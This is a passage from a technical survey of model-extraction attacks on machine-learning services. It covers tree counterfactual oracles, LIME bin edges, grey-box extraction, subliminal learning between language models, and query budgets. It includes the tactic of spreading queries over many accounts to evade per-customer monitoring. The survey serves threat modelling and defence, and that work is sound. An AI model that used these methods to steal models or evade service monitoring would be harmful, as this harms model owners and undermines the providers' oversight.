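requests for $m$ columns. Two columns with one threshold each take at most seven. Ten columns with five thresholds each could take about 121 million. The worst case is a chessboard pattern in which the prediction changes from every box to the next, and real trees are usually simpler, but a forest combines the thresholds of all its trees. Khouna and colleagues also compared their attack with an attacker who knows the tree already and only has to confirm it. They proved that no method that divides the space in this way has a better worst-case ratio to that ideal.

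The attack needs an oracle that returns the truly closest row and accepts any region the attacker names. A practical service may return a row that is merely close. If the attacker can't specify a region, the low-income region in the example takes more queries to check. From its centre, income 20 and debt 50, an ordinary service would report the nearest approval at an income just above 40. The attacker then knows that no approval lies within a distance of 20, but must still check the corners, such as an applicant with no income and a debt of 100. *Cutpurse* judges that deployed explanation services rarely meet this assumption about the oracle. Khouna and colleagues point out that many earlier exact attacks on trees relied on an identifier for the leaf, which is also a demanding assumption.

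### Feature rankings and bin edges

Services more often provide explanations from two methods, SHAP and LIME. SHAP gives each column a positive or negative number for its contribution to the prediction on one row. LIME divides each numeric column into ranges, or bins, and fits a simple model to the target's behaviour around the row. Its output might show that an income between 30,000 and 50,000 counted against the applicant. Both methods rank the columns by importance, and LIME also reveals the edges of its bins.

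Autolycus, a 2024 attack on tabular models, used both kinds of information. It starts from a few real rows, alters the columns that the explanation ranks highest and, when the explanation comes from LIME, moves their values just outside the bin's edges. Autolycus worked well, but nobody knew which part of it was responsible. *Cutpurse* (November 2026) tested the parts separately on five families of target model: logistic regression, naive Bayes (a simple probability model), nearest neighbours, decision trees and random forests. For each of the six datasets, the table gives the lowest and highest change in fidelity that bin edges produced across the five families.

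| Dataset | Rows | Columns | Continuous columns | Classes | Query budget | Effect of bin edges, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | 1,700 | 7 | 7 | 17 | 1,000 | +15.2 to +40.9 |
| Pendigits (pen-written digits) | 10,992 | 16 | 16 | 10 | 1,000 | +0.4 to +18.6 |
| Breast | 569 | 30 | 30 | 2 | 100 | −10.2 to +11.2 |
| Adult | 32,561 | 11 | 3 | 2 | 1,000 | −1.8 to +2.6 |
| Nursery | 12,960 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 1,000 | −0.8 to +5.0 |
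| Mushroom | 8,123 | 21 | 0 | 2 | 1,000 | −8.7 to +13.9 |

To test the rankings, the experimenters replaced the top-ranked columns with randomly chosen ones, changing nothing else in the attack. They repeated this on ten different splits of each dataset, training a new target each time. Over the 30 combinations of dataset and model, using the SHAP ranking instead of random columns changed fidelity by −0.16 points on average, with a 95% interval from −1.77 to +1.35. The LIME ranking changed it by −0.64 points. The rankings helped in some cases and hurt in others. On Mushroom, SHAP rankings raised fidelity by 9.8 points against a decision tree and lowered it by 11.2 against a logistic regression. The researchers found no rule an attacker could use to predict which would happen.

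Bin edges helped by 6.66 points on average and by up to 41 on Crop, but some of that gain may reflect a weak baseline. Without bin edges, the attack moved each value by exactly one unit, whatever the column's scale. In a column that runs from 0 to 300, a one-unit step hardly changes the row.

By default, LIME places its bin edges at the quartiles of a background dataset, the values below which 25%, 50% and 75% of the rows fall. Quartiles depend on the data, not the model, so anyone with similar rows can calculate them. The experiments confirmed that edges calculated this way are good enough. In the 12 cases where bin edges clearly helped, the service's edges were on average 0.71 points worse than edges the attacker computed from a separate tenth of the dataset, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. One row per class was sometimes sufficient. Against the logistic regression on Crop,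 edges from 17 rows added 40.7 points, compared with 40.9 for the service's edges. On Pendigits, one row per class recovered 12.9 of 18.6 points.

The attacker's edges were a poorer replacement for the service's when the attacker's rows left out whole classes. With rows from only 6 of the 17 crops or 4 of the 10 digits, the service's edges were better in all eight cases, by 5.4 points on average. The attacker's edges were still about 20 points better than none. LIME can also place its edges where they best separate the predicted classes, which makes the edges depend on the model. Even then, an attacker with two rows per class and the target's answers to them could compute edges about as good as the service's.

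The researchers then built an attack that asks for no explanations. It has four stages:

1. The attacker computes quartiles from their own rows.
2. They create up to 15 new rows by mixing or altering the rows they have, favouring ones unlike those already in the pool, and query them.
3. They take up to ten pairs of rows that the target puts in different classes. Between the two rows of a pair they query a point about halfway, keep the half in which the prediction changes, and repeat this eight times, which leaves about 1/256 of the original distance.
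4. They alter randomly chosen columns of the rows collected so far, placing values just beside the quartiles, until the query budget runs out.

The table compares the fidelity of this attack with four simpler ones, first averaged over all 30 combinations and then for three of them.

| Attacker's method | Average | Crop, logistic regression | Pendigits, random forest | Nursery, nearest neighbours |
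|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random columns, no bin edges | 68.8% | 38.9% | 47.6% | 69.0% |
| Service's ranking, no bin edges | 69.6% | 39.5% | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Service's ranking and bin edges (Autolycus) | 76.3% | 80.4% | 51.2% | 81.5% |
| Random columns, own bin edges | 76.8% | 82.3% | 56.7% | 76.5% |
| All four stages, no explanations | 80.1% | 91.6% | 73.4% | 71.0% |

On the four datasets with continuous columns, the new attack beat Autolycus by about 7 points and Autolycus without bin edges by 16.3. Withholding the edges thus stops the older attack but not an attacker who computes them. On the two purely categorical datasets, the new attack was 2.5 points worse than Autolycus, because the software had numbered the categories arbitrarily, which made their quartiles meaningless. It could also fall behind with only 100 queries, because its early stages use up many of them.

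*Cutpurse* limits its results to attackers who have real rows from the same kind of data, receive probabilities, and train a substitute of the same family as the target. The experiments use only the default settings of SHAP and LIME, and they do not cover neural networks, targets with very many columns, or data-free attacks. The Breast test set has only 85 rows, so one changed answer moves fidelity by 1.18 points.

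The exclusion of data-free attacks matters most for the threat model. The attackers in Tasumi and colleagues' study had no rows and needed statistics for each column, which LIME's edges provide. If incomes follow a bell curve with a mean of 40,000 and a standard deviation of 15,000, the quartiles lie at about 29,900, 40,000 and 50,100, and an attacker who sees them can work out the mean and standard deviation. An attacker who doesn't know whether a column runs to 1 or to 100,000 could find the edges the most valuable part of the answer. A threat model should still record them under knowledge of the data, as public statistics that the service itself has published.

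### Whether explanations are still the strongest output

An explanation in a table can be worth an exact copy, or nothing.

| Explanation | What the service discloses | Evidence of its value | Can the attacker obtain it otherwise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How the score responds to each column | All weights of a linear model from one query that also returns the probability | With probabilities, by about one extra query per column |
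| SHAP or LIME ranking | Which columns mattered for one row | No systematic gain in choosing columns to alter | Often, with many queries around the row |
| LIME bin edges | Quartiles of the background data | Up to 41 points of fidelity | Yes, from a few similar rows |
| Nearest counterfactual in a chosen region | The exact position of a decision boundary, or proof that there is none | Exact copies of trees and tree ensembles | Only approximately, by searching between rows |

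The right-hand column suggests that it is better to rank outputs by how much an attacker would have to spend to get the same information from predictions than by their type. LIME, for example, computes its explanation from the target's predictions on many altered copies of the row. A customer who receives the explanation gets a summary of all those predictions but pays for only one, and *Cutpurse*, like Autolycus before it, counts a prediction and its explanation as a single query. A service that charged for the predictions behind each explanation would reduce this advantage.

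By that standard, explanations don't always rank above probabilities. Equation solving recovers a logistic regression exactly from its probabilities, so a SHAP ranking of its columns adds nothing. For trees, the counterfactual oracle should rank highest, but it is a much stronger service than most providers offer. For tabular models, the threat model should therefore replace the single level "explanation" with a statement of which explanation the target returns, how exact it is, and whether the attacker can restrict or steer it.

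### Embeddings and pixel-wise outputs

Some models return nothing that could count as a label. An encoder turns a text or a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar inputs get similar lists. Customers use embeddings to search documents or as the input to classifiers of their own. To steal an encoder $e$, the attacker collects embeddings for many inputs and trains a substitute $\hat e$ to reproduce them, for example by minimising the squared distance

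$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \hat e(x_i) - e(x_i) \rVert^2$$

An embedding with 1,000 entries gives the substitute 1,000 numbers to match for each query, whereas a classifier might give one label. The embedding's length also often reveals the width of the encoder's last layer, while an attacker on a language model has to infer the corresponding width from thousands of logits. Carlini and colleagues mention earlier work by Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues on the reverse case, in which the encoder is public and the last layer is private. The attacker can then compute the embeddings locally and only has to find the last layer.

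The order from label to probability to explanation doesn't apply to encoders, because they return only an embedding. A service can make the embedding less informative by rounding its numbers, shortening the vector or returning only the similarity between two inputs, and these steps would be the natural levels for encoders. The thief also doesn't need to reproduce the exact numbers. Rotating all embeddings by the same matrix leaves the distances between them unchanged, so a rotated copy would work just as well for search.

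A segmentation model can return labels or probabilities, as a classifier can, but it returns them for every pixel. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, that means 262,144 labels. Most of them are redundant, since neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object. The outlines are informative because they show where the model's decision changes, for example from road to pavement, whereas a classifier's label for the whole picture doesn't show where any boundary lies. A segmentation model that returns only labels may therefore reveal more per query than an ordinary classifier that returns probabilities. Attackers on the same segmentation model can still be ranked by whether they receive labels or probabilities, but a comparison between tasks must also account for the resolution of the output and the number of classes.

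## What the attacker knows about the architecture and can take from pre-trained models

Oliynyk and colleagues expect two parts of their threat model to carry over easily to other domains: what the attacker knows about the target's architecture, and which pre-trained models the attacker can use. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, matching the architecture hardly helped and pre-training seemed to help a lot. But those experiments compared only convolutional networks, a standard type for images, and these can learn much the same functions. Two tabular models can differ so much that one cannot represent the other's decisions. Nearly all language models use the same basic design, the transformer, so knowing that two of them have the "same architecture" is not very informative.

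### Model families in tables

Anyone attacking a tabular model first needs to know, or guess, its family: whether it is a linear model, a set of decision trees, a neural network or something else. Take the lender from the counterfactual example, whose decision tree approves a loan when income is above 40 and debt is at most 70, both between 0 and 100. On a chart with income along the bottom and debt up the side, the approved applicants fill a rectangle. Every test in a decision tree compares one column with one threshold, so all its boundaries run parallel to the axes. A logistic regression separates approvals from refusals with a single straight line, which may slope:

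$$w_1 \cdot \text{income} + w_2 \cdot \text{debt} + \beta = 0$$

Suppose the attacker trains a logistic regression on the tree's outputs, and applicants are spread evenly across the chart. The best straight line runs from an income of 20 with no debt to an income of 100 with a debt of about 93. It wrongly approves two small triangles of applicants and wrongly refuses a larger one, so its decisions differ from the tree's for 14% of applicants. More queries can't lower that figure, because no straight line does better.

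The reverse mismatch requires more queries instead. Suppose the target is a linear model that approves everyone whose income exceeds their debt. A tree can only approximate the sloping boundary with a staircase. With $k$ steps of equal width, it disagrees with the target on $1/(4k)$ of applicants, so an error of 1% takes 25 steps and an error of 0.1% takes 250. The attacker has to locate each step with queries. An attacker who knew the target was a logistic regression could recover its parameters exactly with three queries that return probabilities.

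A neural network is a safer guess than either, since it can approximate both kinds of boundary. Pereira and colleagues attacked all their targets with the same substitute, a network with one hidden layer of 32 units. Its average fidelity was about seven points lower against the two tree ensembles than against an ordinary neural network. It did no better against TabTransformer, which is itself a neural network, so the mismatch between model families may not explain the gap. Attacking the same trees with a tree-based substitute as well would be a cleaner test, but the experiment did not include one.

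Pereira and colleagues also used the target's model family to decide how much to soften its probabilities, because tree ensembles tend to return more extreme probabilities than neural networks. The usual method divides the logits by a temperature $T$ before turning them into probabilities. Their attack set $T$ to 1 for the ordinary neural network, 1.5 for the random forest and 2 for XGBoost. In a two-class problem, $T = 2$ turns a probability of 98% into 87.5%. An attacker who didn't know the model family would have to guess $T$.

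An attacker can often identify a model's family from the probabilities it returns. The log-odds of a logistic regression, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, change at a constant rate along any straight line through the input space, so the log-odds at the midpoint between two inputs must be exactly the average of the log-odds at those inputs. A decision tree gives the same probability for many neighbouring inputs and then jumps. A basic nearest-neighbour model that consults five rows can return only multiples of 20%. These checks take a few dozen queries at most, although rounding makes them less reliable and a service that returns only labels rules most of them out. *Cutpurse* always uses substitutes from the target's family and, like earlier work, assumes that an attacker can identify that family. A study of tabular models should therefore report whether the attacker was told the family or had to find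 it out.

### Preprocessing as part of the model

An attacker who chooses the right model family can still fail to match the steps that turn a customer's form into numbers. Suppose a lender codes marital status as 0 for single, 1 for married and 2 for divorced. A logistic regression multiplies this number by one weight, so the effect of being married must be halfway between the effects of the other two. If the attacker's numbering puts a different category in the middle, the substitute cannot reproduce the target. Using a separate yes-or-no column for each category avoids this problem but adds more weights to estimate.

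How much preprocessing matters depends on the model family. Rescaling a column makes no difference to a decision tree, whose thresholds shift to match, or to a logistic regression, which adjusts the column's weight. It does affect a nearest-neighbour model, because income in dollars will outweigh age in years when the model computes distances between rows. Taking the logarithm of income also leaves a tree unaffected, but it makes a linear model's boundary curved in terms of raw income. An attacker who has the family right but the transformation wrong would then be fitting a straight boundary to a curved one.

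An attacker who doesn't know the range of a column may be able to estimate it from a public description. Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model*, needed plausible limits for each numeric column without looking at sensitive data. They gave a language model the public descriptions of five datasets and asked it for the limits. On four of the five, their classifier did about as well with these guesses as with the true minima and maxima. A thief would probably do worse, since these were well-known public datasets that the language model may have read about, and their columns had informative descriptions, which a column labelled only "V17" would lack.

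### Shared base networks in image classifiers

An attacker using pre-trained models can try to match the owner's starting point or use the strongest model available. Raj and Varma's results allow a comparison of these choices, though that wasn't their aim. They attacked the same targets with substitutes built on either ViT-L/16, the largest Vision Transformer in their study, or the public network the owner had used. As in their CIFAR-10 attack, the target returned only labels, and both owner and attacker trained just a final layer on a frozen public network. The table shows fidelity on two tasks, recognising 67 kinds of indoor scene and 256 kinds of object.

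| Owner's public network | Scenes: ViT-L/16 | Scenes: owner's network | Objects: ViT-L/16 | Objects: owner's network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 40.2% | 41.9% | 46.2% | 25.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 39.6% | 45.2% | 52.4% | 44.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 44.7% | 42.7% | 44.8% | 34.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 36.7% | 39.8% | 56.8% | 38.3% |
| ViT-S/16 | 49.7% | 58.7% | 54.2% | 61.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 46.8% | 51.5% | 54.7% | 61.1% |

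When the owner had used one of the smaller Vision Transformers, using the same network raised the attacker's fidelity by 5 to 9 points. When the owner had used a ResNet, using the same network made little consistent difference on the scene task and lowered fidelity by 7 to 21 points on the object task. Repeating the attack with ViT-L/16 on both sides changed fidelity by about 2 points on each task, so the smallest gaps in the table mean little. A strong public network can evidently help an attacker more than the owner's own network. In another test, against a ResNet-18 target trained on CIFAR-10, a substitute built on ResNet-34 reached 64.5%, while one built on a Vision Transformer from CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, reached 77.1%.

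Raj and Varma conclude that models built on large public networks, called foundation models, are easier to steal. To explain this, they plot how the networks represent CIFAR-10 images. The larger Vision Transformers separated the images into distinct groups before the owner did any training, so the owner's final layer added little for a thief to learn. The size of the pre-training data may also contribute, since the Vision Transformers were pre-trained on 14 million images and the ResNets on 1.2 million. The targets built on Vision Transformers were also more accurate, so the owner's and thief's models could agree more often simply because both were right.

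The conclusion is weaker when the owner retrains the whole network. In that case, the ViT-L/16 substitute's fidelity on CIFAR-10 was between about 91% and 94% for all six targets, and targets built on Vision Transformers no longer stood out. On indoor scenes, fidelity still differed, at 41% against the ResNet-18 target and 54% against the ViT-B/16 target.

### Grey-box extraction

Some of these fidelity figures are surprisingly low. If the owner freezes a public ResNet-18 and the attacker uses the same network, the two models differ only in their final layers. On CIFAR-10 that layer has 5,130 weights, yet after 5,000 queries the substitute agreed with the target on just 69.4% of test pictures. The missing ingredient is the probabilities. Let $e(x)$ be the list of $h$ numbers that the frozen network computes for input $x$. The target's logit for class $i$ is $a_i \cdot e(x) + b_i$, so for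 any two classes

$$\log p_i - \log p_K = (a_i - a_K) \cdot e(x) + (b_i - b_K)$$

The attacker can compute $e(x)$ locally, which leaves $h + 1$ unknowns for each comparison between class $K$ and another class. Each set of returned probabilities gives one equation per comparison, so $h + 1$ suitable queries determine all of the target's predictions. For ResNet-18, $h$ is 512, so 513 such queries would be enough. A label shows only which class had the largest logit, so it gives inequalities instead of equations. The pictures in this attack also came from a different distribution than the test set. Knowing the owner's base network therefore helps the attacker far more when the service also returns probabilities.

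Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues studied this situation for language models and called it grey-box extraction, because the attacker can see inside one part of the target but not the other. The smaller version of BERT turns a text into 768 numbers. If an owner froze it, added a classifier and returned unrounded probabilities, 769 queries would be enough by the same calculation. Krishna and colleagues used 67,349 queries to attack a sentiment classifier. Their task was harder because the owner had adjusted all of BERT's weights, so $e(x)$ was no longer public.

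Many owners choose something between freezing a model and retraining all of it. A common method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, keeps each original weight matrix $W_0$ and adds a small correction:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

Here $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. If $W_0$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank $r$ is 8, the correction has 65,536 numbers and $W_0$ has 16.8 million. An attacker who has $W_0$ therefore needs to learn only 0.4% as many numbers as $W_0$ contains, but can't find them by solving a simple system of equations.

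### Subliminal learning and the exact base model

Knowing only the architecture of a general-purpose language model helps an attacker very little. It is more useful to know which trained model the owner started from. With the architecture, the attacker knows how many layers to create and how wide to make them, but training them from random weights would take an enormous body of text. The logit attack recovers the width, but the width doesn't identify the weights. For example, Pythia-6.9B and LLaMA 7B are both 4,096 wide and have nothing else in common that would help an attacker turn one into the other.

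Research on subliminal learning is the best evidence of how useful that fact is. Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025. In their main experiment, they instructed a language model to love a particular animal, such as owls, and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything but numbers and trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's far more often than before. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) states the original condition that teacher and student must share a base model.

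A simplified calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights of the base model and $\theta_0 + \Delta$ those of the teacher, where $\Delta$ is small. The student starts at $\theta_0$ and learns to match the teacher's numerical outputs on some input, with the squared difference as its loss. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, the two models' outputs differ by about $J\Delta$. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ then changes the student's weights by

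$$\delta = \eta J^\top J \Delta, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta = \eta \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The step never points away from the teacher, whatever the input is about, so training on numbers can also move the student toward the teacher's animal preferences. If the student starts from different weights, the step may point away from the teacher, because their outputs differ for many reasons unrelated to $\Delta$.

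Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested which parts of "the same model" matter for subliminal learning. They trained students on filtered numbers, using small open models from the Pythia and OLMo families. Most of the Pythia models had 160 million weights. Each treated student had a control that learned from an unbiased model's numbers. The table gives the share of treated students whose preference for the animal exceeded that of every control, and how much those students' preference rose over their matched control. The first four rows are for Pythia.

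| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

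A shared base model is therefore not necessary, since even the weakest combination beat every control more often than expected by chance, but it accounts for most of the effect. Two Pythia models with identical architecture and independently drawn initial weights passed on no more than a Pythia and an OLMo did. For language models, this is fairly direct evidence that matching the architecture adds little compared with matching the weights. The rows come from separate sets of runs, so small differences between them deserve little trust. The gap was also smaller for pairs of OLMo models, where the median rise was 9.6 points for the same model and 2.5 when both initial weights and training text differed.

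Other conditions are in dispute. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced the effect to a single direction in the model's internal activity. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activity along this direction, and training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activity along nearly the same one. Traits that the researchers could not produce by adding such a shift artificially also did not pass to the student. A direction from one model helped to predict that model's numbers, but directions from OLMo made OLMo worse at predicting numbers written by Qwen, another open model. This would explain why so little passes between unrelated models.

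Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, consider the effect fragile. When they trained Qwen students on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred wolves, the share of answers naming a wolf was 1% at LoRA rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512, compared with 8.9% before training. At rank 32, the share fell to 12.9% when they removed the standard opening instruction that the student had seen in training. They saw no effect when they trained all the weights instead of a LoRA correction. Tang and colleagues did see an effect when they trained all the weights of a model about forty times smaller, so model size or training settings may explain the disagreement. Their strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's command of language.

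Whether a shared base model helps also depends on how much of the teacher's output the attacker sees. In a second set of experiments, Tang and colleagues let the student write its own text and gave it the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. All the students then moved toward the teacher's preference, and sharing a base model brought no consistent advantage. Commercial services don't give attackers this access, which would require scoring the attacker's own text over the whole vocabulary. Attackers usually get only text, and in that case the choice of base model does matter.

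None of these studies measured how faithfully a substitute copies a target, and most attackers would not be trying to copy a preference for wolves. The results still suggest that an attacker who starts from the owner's base model may pick up behaviour that the queries did not cover, which would raise fidelity without extra queries. This applies to services built on openly released models. If the developer has never released the base version, the attacker must start from a different one, even if they know exactly what the target is.

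### Tabular foundation models

Until recently, attackers had almost no pre-trained models to draw on for tabular data. Photographs share edges and textures, and texts share words, but a hospital's columns have little in common with a bank's, and most owners trained a tree ensemble from scratch. TabPFN changed that. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025) explain in *TabPFN* that the model is a transformer with about 7 million weights, which its developers trained once on roughly 130 million artificial datasets. They generated each dataset from a random network of causes and effects, hid some of the labels, and trained the model to predict them from the rest of the data.

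An owner who uses TabPFN doesn't need to train anything. They supply a table of labelled rows, called the context, together with a new row $x$, and the model returns probabilities for its label in a single pass. If $D$ is the context, the output approximates

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int \pi(y \mid x)\, p(\pi \mid D)\, d\pi$$

where $\pi$ is one possible relationship between columns and labels. The model in effect averages the predictions of all the relationships it learned to expect, giving more weight to those that fit the table. Version 2 accepts up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, according to Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*.

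With TabPFN, anyone can download the weights, so the attacker's target is the table of training data that distinguishes one owner's service from another's. For an image classifier, the target is the model, and the threat model lists training data as something that helps the attacker. The owner of an image classifier can also delete the photographs after training, because the weights hold everything the service needs. Alrawajfeh and colleagues point out that TabPFN's context rows, or representations computed from them, must remain available whenever the model makes a prediction. An attacker who obtained the table would have an exact copy of an unmodified service without sending any queries.

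No published study appears to have tried to steal a tabular foundation model, either by imitating its predictions or by rebuilding its table. Imitation looks easy in principle, because the attacker could send rows $x_1, \dots, x_n$, store the answers, and use these pairs as the context for their own copy of TabPFN, again with no training. It is unknown how many rows this would take or whether invented rows would work as well as real ones.

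There is better evidence that predictions leak information about the table. In a membership-inference attack, an attacker who has a person's record tries to find out whether it was in the owner's data, typically by checking whether the model is unusually confident about it. Alrawajfeh and colleagues ran such an attack on TabPFN and TabICL, a similar model, with records of maternal health risk as the context. For the most exposed record, the attack was right almost every time. *TabPATE* (2026) attacked TabPFN 2.5 on the German Credit dataset and got an AUC of 0.88, which is the probability that the attack scores a random member of the table higher than a random outsider. Guessing would give 0.5. Against two language models that received the same kind of table as text, the AUCs were 0.73 and 0.74. Confirming a record the attacker already has is much easier than reconstructing an unknown one,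 so these results don't show that anyone could recover the whole table.

PrivTab, the model that Alrawajfeh and colleagues propose, condenses the context into a summary, adds a measured amount of random noise, and makes all its predictions from the result. The noise limits what anyone can learn about a single row, and membership attacks on PrivTab did little better than guessing at most of the tested privacy levels. PrivTab isn't designed to prevent theft of the model's behaviour. A thief who collects its answers still gets whatever general patterns remain in the summary, which is meant to preserve them.

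Attackers can also use tabular foundation models as stand-ins for a target model. Djilani and colleagues altered inputs until TabPFN or TabICL misclassified them. Many of these inputs also fooled random forests and XGBoost, though neural networks for tabular data were less affected. An attacker who only wants to fool a target model might therefore not need to copy it first, provided they have suitable labelled rows to use as context.

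### Knowledge or capability

Oliynyk and colleagues list the availability of pre-trained models under the attacker's knowledge. Availability is a resource, like money for queries, and is separate from information about the target, such as which base model the owner used. An attacker may have access to pre-trained models without knowing which one the owner used, or may know which one it was but be unable to obtain it.

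| | Attacker can obtain the owner's base model | Attacker cannot obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker knows which it is | Start from the same weights; solve for the last layer if the rest is frozen and the service returns probabilities | Start from the strongest public model; the knowledge is of little use |
| Attacker does not know | Start from the strongest public model, or try several candidates | Start from the strongest public model |

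Pre-training therefore needs separate entries under capability and knowledge. The capability entry should state which pre-trained models the attacker can download and has the hardware to train. Raj and Varma's results show that this matters even when the owner used something else. The knowledge entry should state whether the attacker knows the owner's base model and how the owner adapted it, whether by adding a layer to a frozen network, applying a small correction such as LoRA, retraining everything, or supplying a table. For language models, this entry could replace "same or different architecture". For tabular models, the architecture entry should name the model family and state what the attacker knows about the preprocessing.

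An attacker who doesn't know which model a service runs on can sometimes use extra computing power to find out. If the attacker suspects one of five public models, they can train a substitute from each on the same stored answers, holding some back, and see which substitute best predicts the held-back answers. This takes five times the computing power of training one substitute but no additional queries.

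## The query budget and other ways to obtain answers

Oliynyk and colleagues expect the query budget, the only attacker capability in their threat model, to apply to any query attack with only the scale of the numbers changed. Anyone can count queries in any domain, but the count measures what an attacker can do only if the answers are of similar size and the attacker has no other way to get them. Image classifiers meet both conditions reasonably well. Language models meet neither, and tabular models sometimes do not meet the second.

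### The budget and the number needed

The budget limits the attacker from outside, whereas the number of queries an attack needs depends on what the attacker wants and already knows. If $n(g)$ is the smallest number of queries that achieves a goal $g$, and $B$ is the budget, the attack is feasible only when

$$n(g) \leq B$$

Suppose an attacker wants a copy with 85% fidelity to the ResNet-34 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, and the service limits each customer to 10,000 queries. With CIFAR-10 pictures, the attacker would succeed, because a pre-trained ResNet-18 passed 85% somewhere between 1,000 and 5,000 queries. With CINIC-10 pictures, the substitute was just short of 85% at 10,000 queries, and with generated pictures it reached only 77% at 45,000, so the limit would stop both of these attacks.

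The number of queries needed also depends on how exact the copy must be. An attacker can locate a threshold in a decision tree by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. In a column that spans $b$ units, finding the threshold to within $\epsilon$ takes about $\log_2(b/\epsilon)$ queries. For incomes between 0 and 100,000, that means 7 queries to get within 1,000 and 17 to get within 1.

Papers usually report how many queries the experimenters sent, which may be more than the attack needed. Most of the image experiments that Oliynyk and colleagues collected used fewer than 50,000 queries, with an especially large group between 10,000 and 50,000. Hardly any used between 50,000 and 100,000, or between 500,000 and a million. More used over a million, because many data-free attacks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, sent that many.

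Most attacks used between 0.01 and 1 query per picture in the target's training set. Data-free attacks with millions of queries used at least 100 per training picture, or at least five million for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures. Oliynyk and colleagues doubt that such attacks threaten complex tasks in practice, since even these figures come from very small, low-resolution pictures. The data-free attack with Stable Diffusion images is an exception because it used only 10,000 queries, or 0.2 per training picture.

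### What deployed systems allow

Before co-writing the image threat model, Kathrin Grosse led a survey of 271 people who work on AI systems in industry. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked them how many queries their system accepts and compared the replies with the numbers of queries in 40 papers on model stealing.

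| Number of queries | Respondents whose systems allow it | Papers that use it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

The remaining 19.1% gave no answer. Companies tend to allow either almost no queries or unlimited queries, while most researchers design attacks for the range in between. An attack that needs more than 100,000 queries would fit the limits of at most 16.7% of these systems, and one that needs fewer than 100 might fit those of up to 44.4%. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to give attackers too many queries. Oliynyk and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they cite the survey as evidence that most models accept no queries at all. That was the most common answer, but even among those who answered the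 question, only 45% gave it.

The survey is a limited guide to current services. It ran from April to July 2023, and the researchers did not send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so the results describe companies' own models more than they describe commercial language models. In the questions about access, the researchers also grouped a company's clients with its employees and asked about outsiders separately, although the usual attacker in this research is a paying client.

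A limit per customer is also different from a limit per attacker. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that a monitoring system may cut off a suspicious customer after as few as 100 queries, even where the service sets no limit. An attacker with $m$ accounts, each good for $q$ queries before the service closes it, has a budget of roughly

$$B = m \cdot q$$

An attacker with 1,000 accounts could make 100,000 queries at 100 queries per account. The query budget therefore depends on how many accounts the attacker can open and how quickly the provider notices that the accounts belong together.

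### Queries, tokens and price

A CIFAR-10 classifier that returns only a label gives the attacker at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits of information per query. A language model that chooses from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can give up to $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$ bits per token. A single answer of 1,000 tokens could therefore hold as many bits as 5,000 labels, and nine such answers as many as 45,000. The real figure is lower because much of a text is predictable from what comes before. Nine answers would also not be enough to copy a language model, which has far more behaviour to copy than a classifier. Query counts for the two kinds of model are therefore not directly comparable.

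The number of requests also depends on how an attacker splits up the work. One prompt can contain twenty questions, and a single programming task can take fifty requests. Output tokens are therefore a better measure of how much text an attacker has collected. When Anthropic assessed its October defences against distillation, for instance, it counted the reasoning tokens that attackers extracted instead of their requests. Token counts have weaknesses too, since each developer divides text into tokens differently and a classifier returns none.

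Price can measure the query budget in every domain, and Shafran and colleagues need this measure to ask whether theft is cheaper than honest training. Price isn't proportional to the number of queries or the amount of output. If each of fifty steps in a programming session adds 1,000 tokens and the attacker's software resends the whole history each time, the attacker pays for about 1.2 million input tokens to collect 50,000 tokens of output, before any discount for repeated text. The price of the queries also excludes the cost of training the substitute and finding a suitable architecture for it. Oliynyk and colleagues say there is no settled way to estimate the cost of building the target from scratch.

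They also discuss two relative measures, which divide the number of queries $Q$ by the number of parameters in the target, $|\theta|$, or by the number of samples in its training set, $|D|$:

$$E_\theta = \frac{Q}{|\theta|}, \qquad E_D = \frac{Q}{|D|}$$

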